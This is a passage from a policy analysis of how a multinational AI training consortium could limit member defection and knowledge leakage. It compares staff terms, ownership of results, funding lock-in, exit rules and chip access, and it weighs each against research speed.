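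Members would probably all want to work on the first stage of training, which teaches the skills that are hardest to get elsewhere. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas because they want commercial needs to decide who does what. Their approach should help the project work quickly, but a government that gave up its own training team would have no guarantee of getting that work back. Rotating staff between tasks would be fairer, but would undo much of the protection against leakage that comes from dividing the work.

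Dividing the computing between countries also slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model with 1.3 billion parameters took about twice as long to train when the work was spread over several sites. The slowdown could be different for a much larger model. Abecassis and colleagues point to a Franco-British project on linking separate computing centres, but they still want only a few core facilities, so that enough good researchers work in the same place.

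The location of these facilities also affects trust. As with Urenco's plants, more sites would make more members feel they were getting something for their money. But a host that left the project would have a building, computers and a local team with which to start a national programme.

Secrecy between teams can cause a project's programmes to lose touch with one another. To prevent this, Petropoulos and colleagues would employ systems engineers, technically trained staff who follow the work of the whole institution. They note that DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7–9 percent of its research budget on such people in 2017. Systems engineers could recover some of the speed lost by dividing the work, but they would also understand better than almost anyone how the parts fitted together, which would make them excellent recruits for a national programme.

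### Staff terms

Security rules for staff mostly address spying. Under the protection Belfield thinks necessary against hostile states, researchers might have to hold a particular citizenship, work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. He expects this to seriously damage recruitment and the speed of research. It would also do little about member leakage, since a vetted British engineer who went home to work on a British programme would not be a spy.

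Pay is a more direct way to keep people. Researchers at American laboratories stay largely because they would otherwise lose shares they have yet to receive. Leicht expects to spend at least $10 billion compensating recruits for such losses. A pooled project could similarly hold back part of its staff's salaries for several years. This would not slow the research, and because it would treat all the members alike, it should do little harm to trust. But another employer could compensate staff for the withheld pay, as Leicht proposes to do for shares, and a government determined to have its own model might consider that cheap.

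How a project recruits also affects how many people leave. National governments could lend it their own employees, who would have jobs to return to, or the project could employ people permanently. Permanent staff would probably be less likely to join a national programme, but governments might be reluctant to give up their best researchers for good. Abecassis and colleagues want to "call home" some of the many leading researchers who come from outside the United States and China. An appeal to national loyalty might work well, but a member's government could later make the same appeal to draw its people away.

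The founders could also agree that no member would put returning staff to work on a competing frontier model for, say, two years. This rule would bind governments instead of individuals, so it would not depend on employment law, which differs greatly between countries. It would not slow the project. AI changes so fast that what the staff learned might lose much of its value in two years. But members that regard training as part of what they paid for would resent the rule, and it would be difficult to enforce against a government that let a private company do the hiring.

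### Ownership of results

Shared ownership is best for research speed, since every team can build on what the others find. Under the terms Abecassis and colleagues suggest, a member could probably also use the joint secrets at home without breaking any rule. The founders could limit this by granting the secrets only for agreed purposes, such as adapting the joint model. They would then have to decide when adapting a model becomes building a new one, and the legal work would slow research.

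Alternatively, a separate company could own the know-how and license the results, as ETC does with centrifuges. Members would lose less trust in this arrangement if they jointly controlled the company and had a right to its products. Licensing would suit finished models better than research methods, which staff remember no matter who owns them.

Companies that grow out of the project can also take know-how to outsiders. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo AI, a Finnish company that received support from public supercomputers in Finland and the European Union before the American chip maker AMD bought it in 2024. Members could demand a say in any such sale, which would protect them against paying for a foreign company's training. But investors would offer less for a company they could not freely sell, and researchers might be slower to start one.

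Founders would benefit from settling these terms before the work begins, because changing them would be harder once each member knew which results it wanted for itself. The European laboratory launched in December 2026 did not do this for its licences.

### Locked-in funding

Locked-in funding is meant to keep the pool together. In the illustrative calculation, cutting the risk of break-up from 10 to 5 percent would lower the chance of a national programme from 6 to 5.5 percent. The gain is small, but it would not require hiding anything from the researchers.

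Leicht would make members forfeit their initial investment if they left too early. This penalty is weakest when the project is struggling, which is also when members are most likely to leave. Their shares are worth little by then, but their staff have still learned a great deal. If the project prospers, the shares become more valuable and members have good reason to stay.

Secure funding should speed up research, because the project can order chips and hire people years ahead. Belfield expects a new partnership to be too late to buy the current generation of chips, so it would have to commit to the next one in advance. But guaranteed funding can also keep a failing project running. Tan and colleagues want clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company does not deliver. They would start small, with a team of ten people working for three months and about $150,000 of computing time.

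As a compromise, Belfield proposes starting with a pilot and deciding on each larger stage after the previous one, with a new decision every one to two years. Members could build trust without risking everything at the start, but each decision would also give them a chance to leave with their newly trained staff. The founders could reduce this problem by locking in the money for each stage until it was finished. Leicht would probably object that a cautious start could not reach the frontier, since he thinks a half-sized version of his project would be worse than none.

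### Exit rules

A good exit rule has to make staying attractive without making governments afraid to join. For example, a departing member could keep the model weights it already had but lose access to new research, and still be barred from sharing the project's secrets with outsiders. It would then have less need to rush into a national programme to keep its public services running, but it would also find it easier to leave. Harsher terms might lead cautious governments to refuse to join, or to keep their best people at home in case they were later trapped in the project.

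Exit rules would slow research somewhat even if no member left, because the project would have to keep records of who had seen which results and make sure that no essential task depended on one country's staff. These precautions might be useful anyway, since researchers also resign for ordinary reasons.

Founders should be particularly careful about the host country. Any member that leaves takes its people with it, but the host could also keep the computers. The other members could ask for backup copies of the models and some computing capacity elsewhere, though they would then have to buy more equipment than they needed. Founders should settle these terms at the start, which the wartime atomic partners did not do.

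Limiting access to chips could deter members from leaving more than any promise would. In the later stages of Belfield's partnership, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the joint project first, or only to it. A country that left would have skilled people but would have to use older chips, so its chance of success after a break-up might be well below 50 percent. Belfield admits that this would concentrate power and could reduce the variety of approaches developers try, which might slow research. Allies might also feel they had no choice but to join. A coalition without the United States could not use this restraint against a former member, because the coalition would itself depend on American chips.
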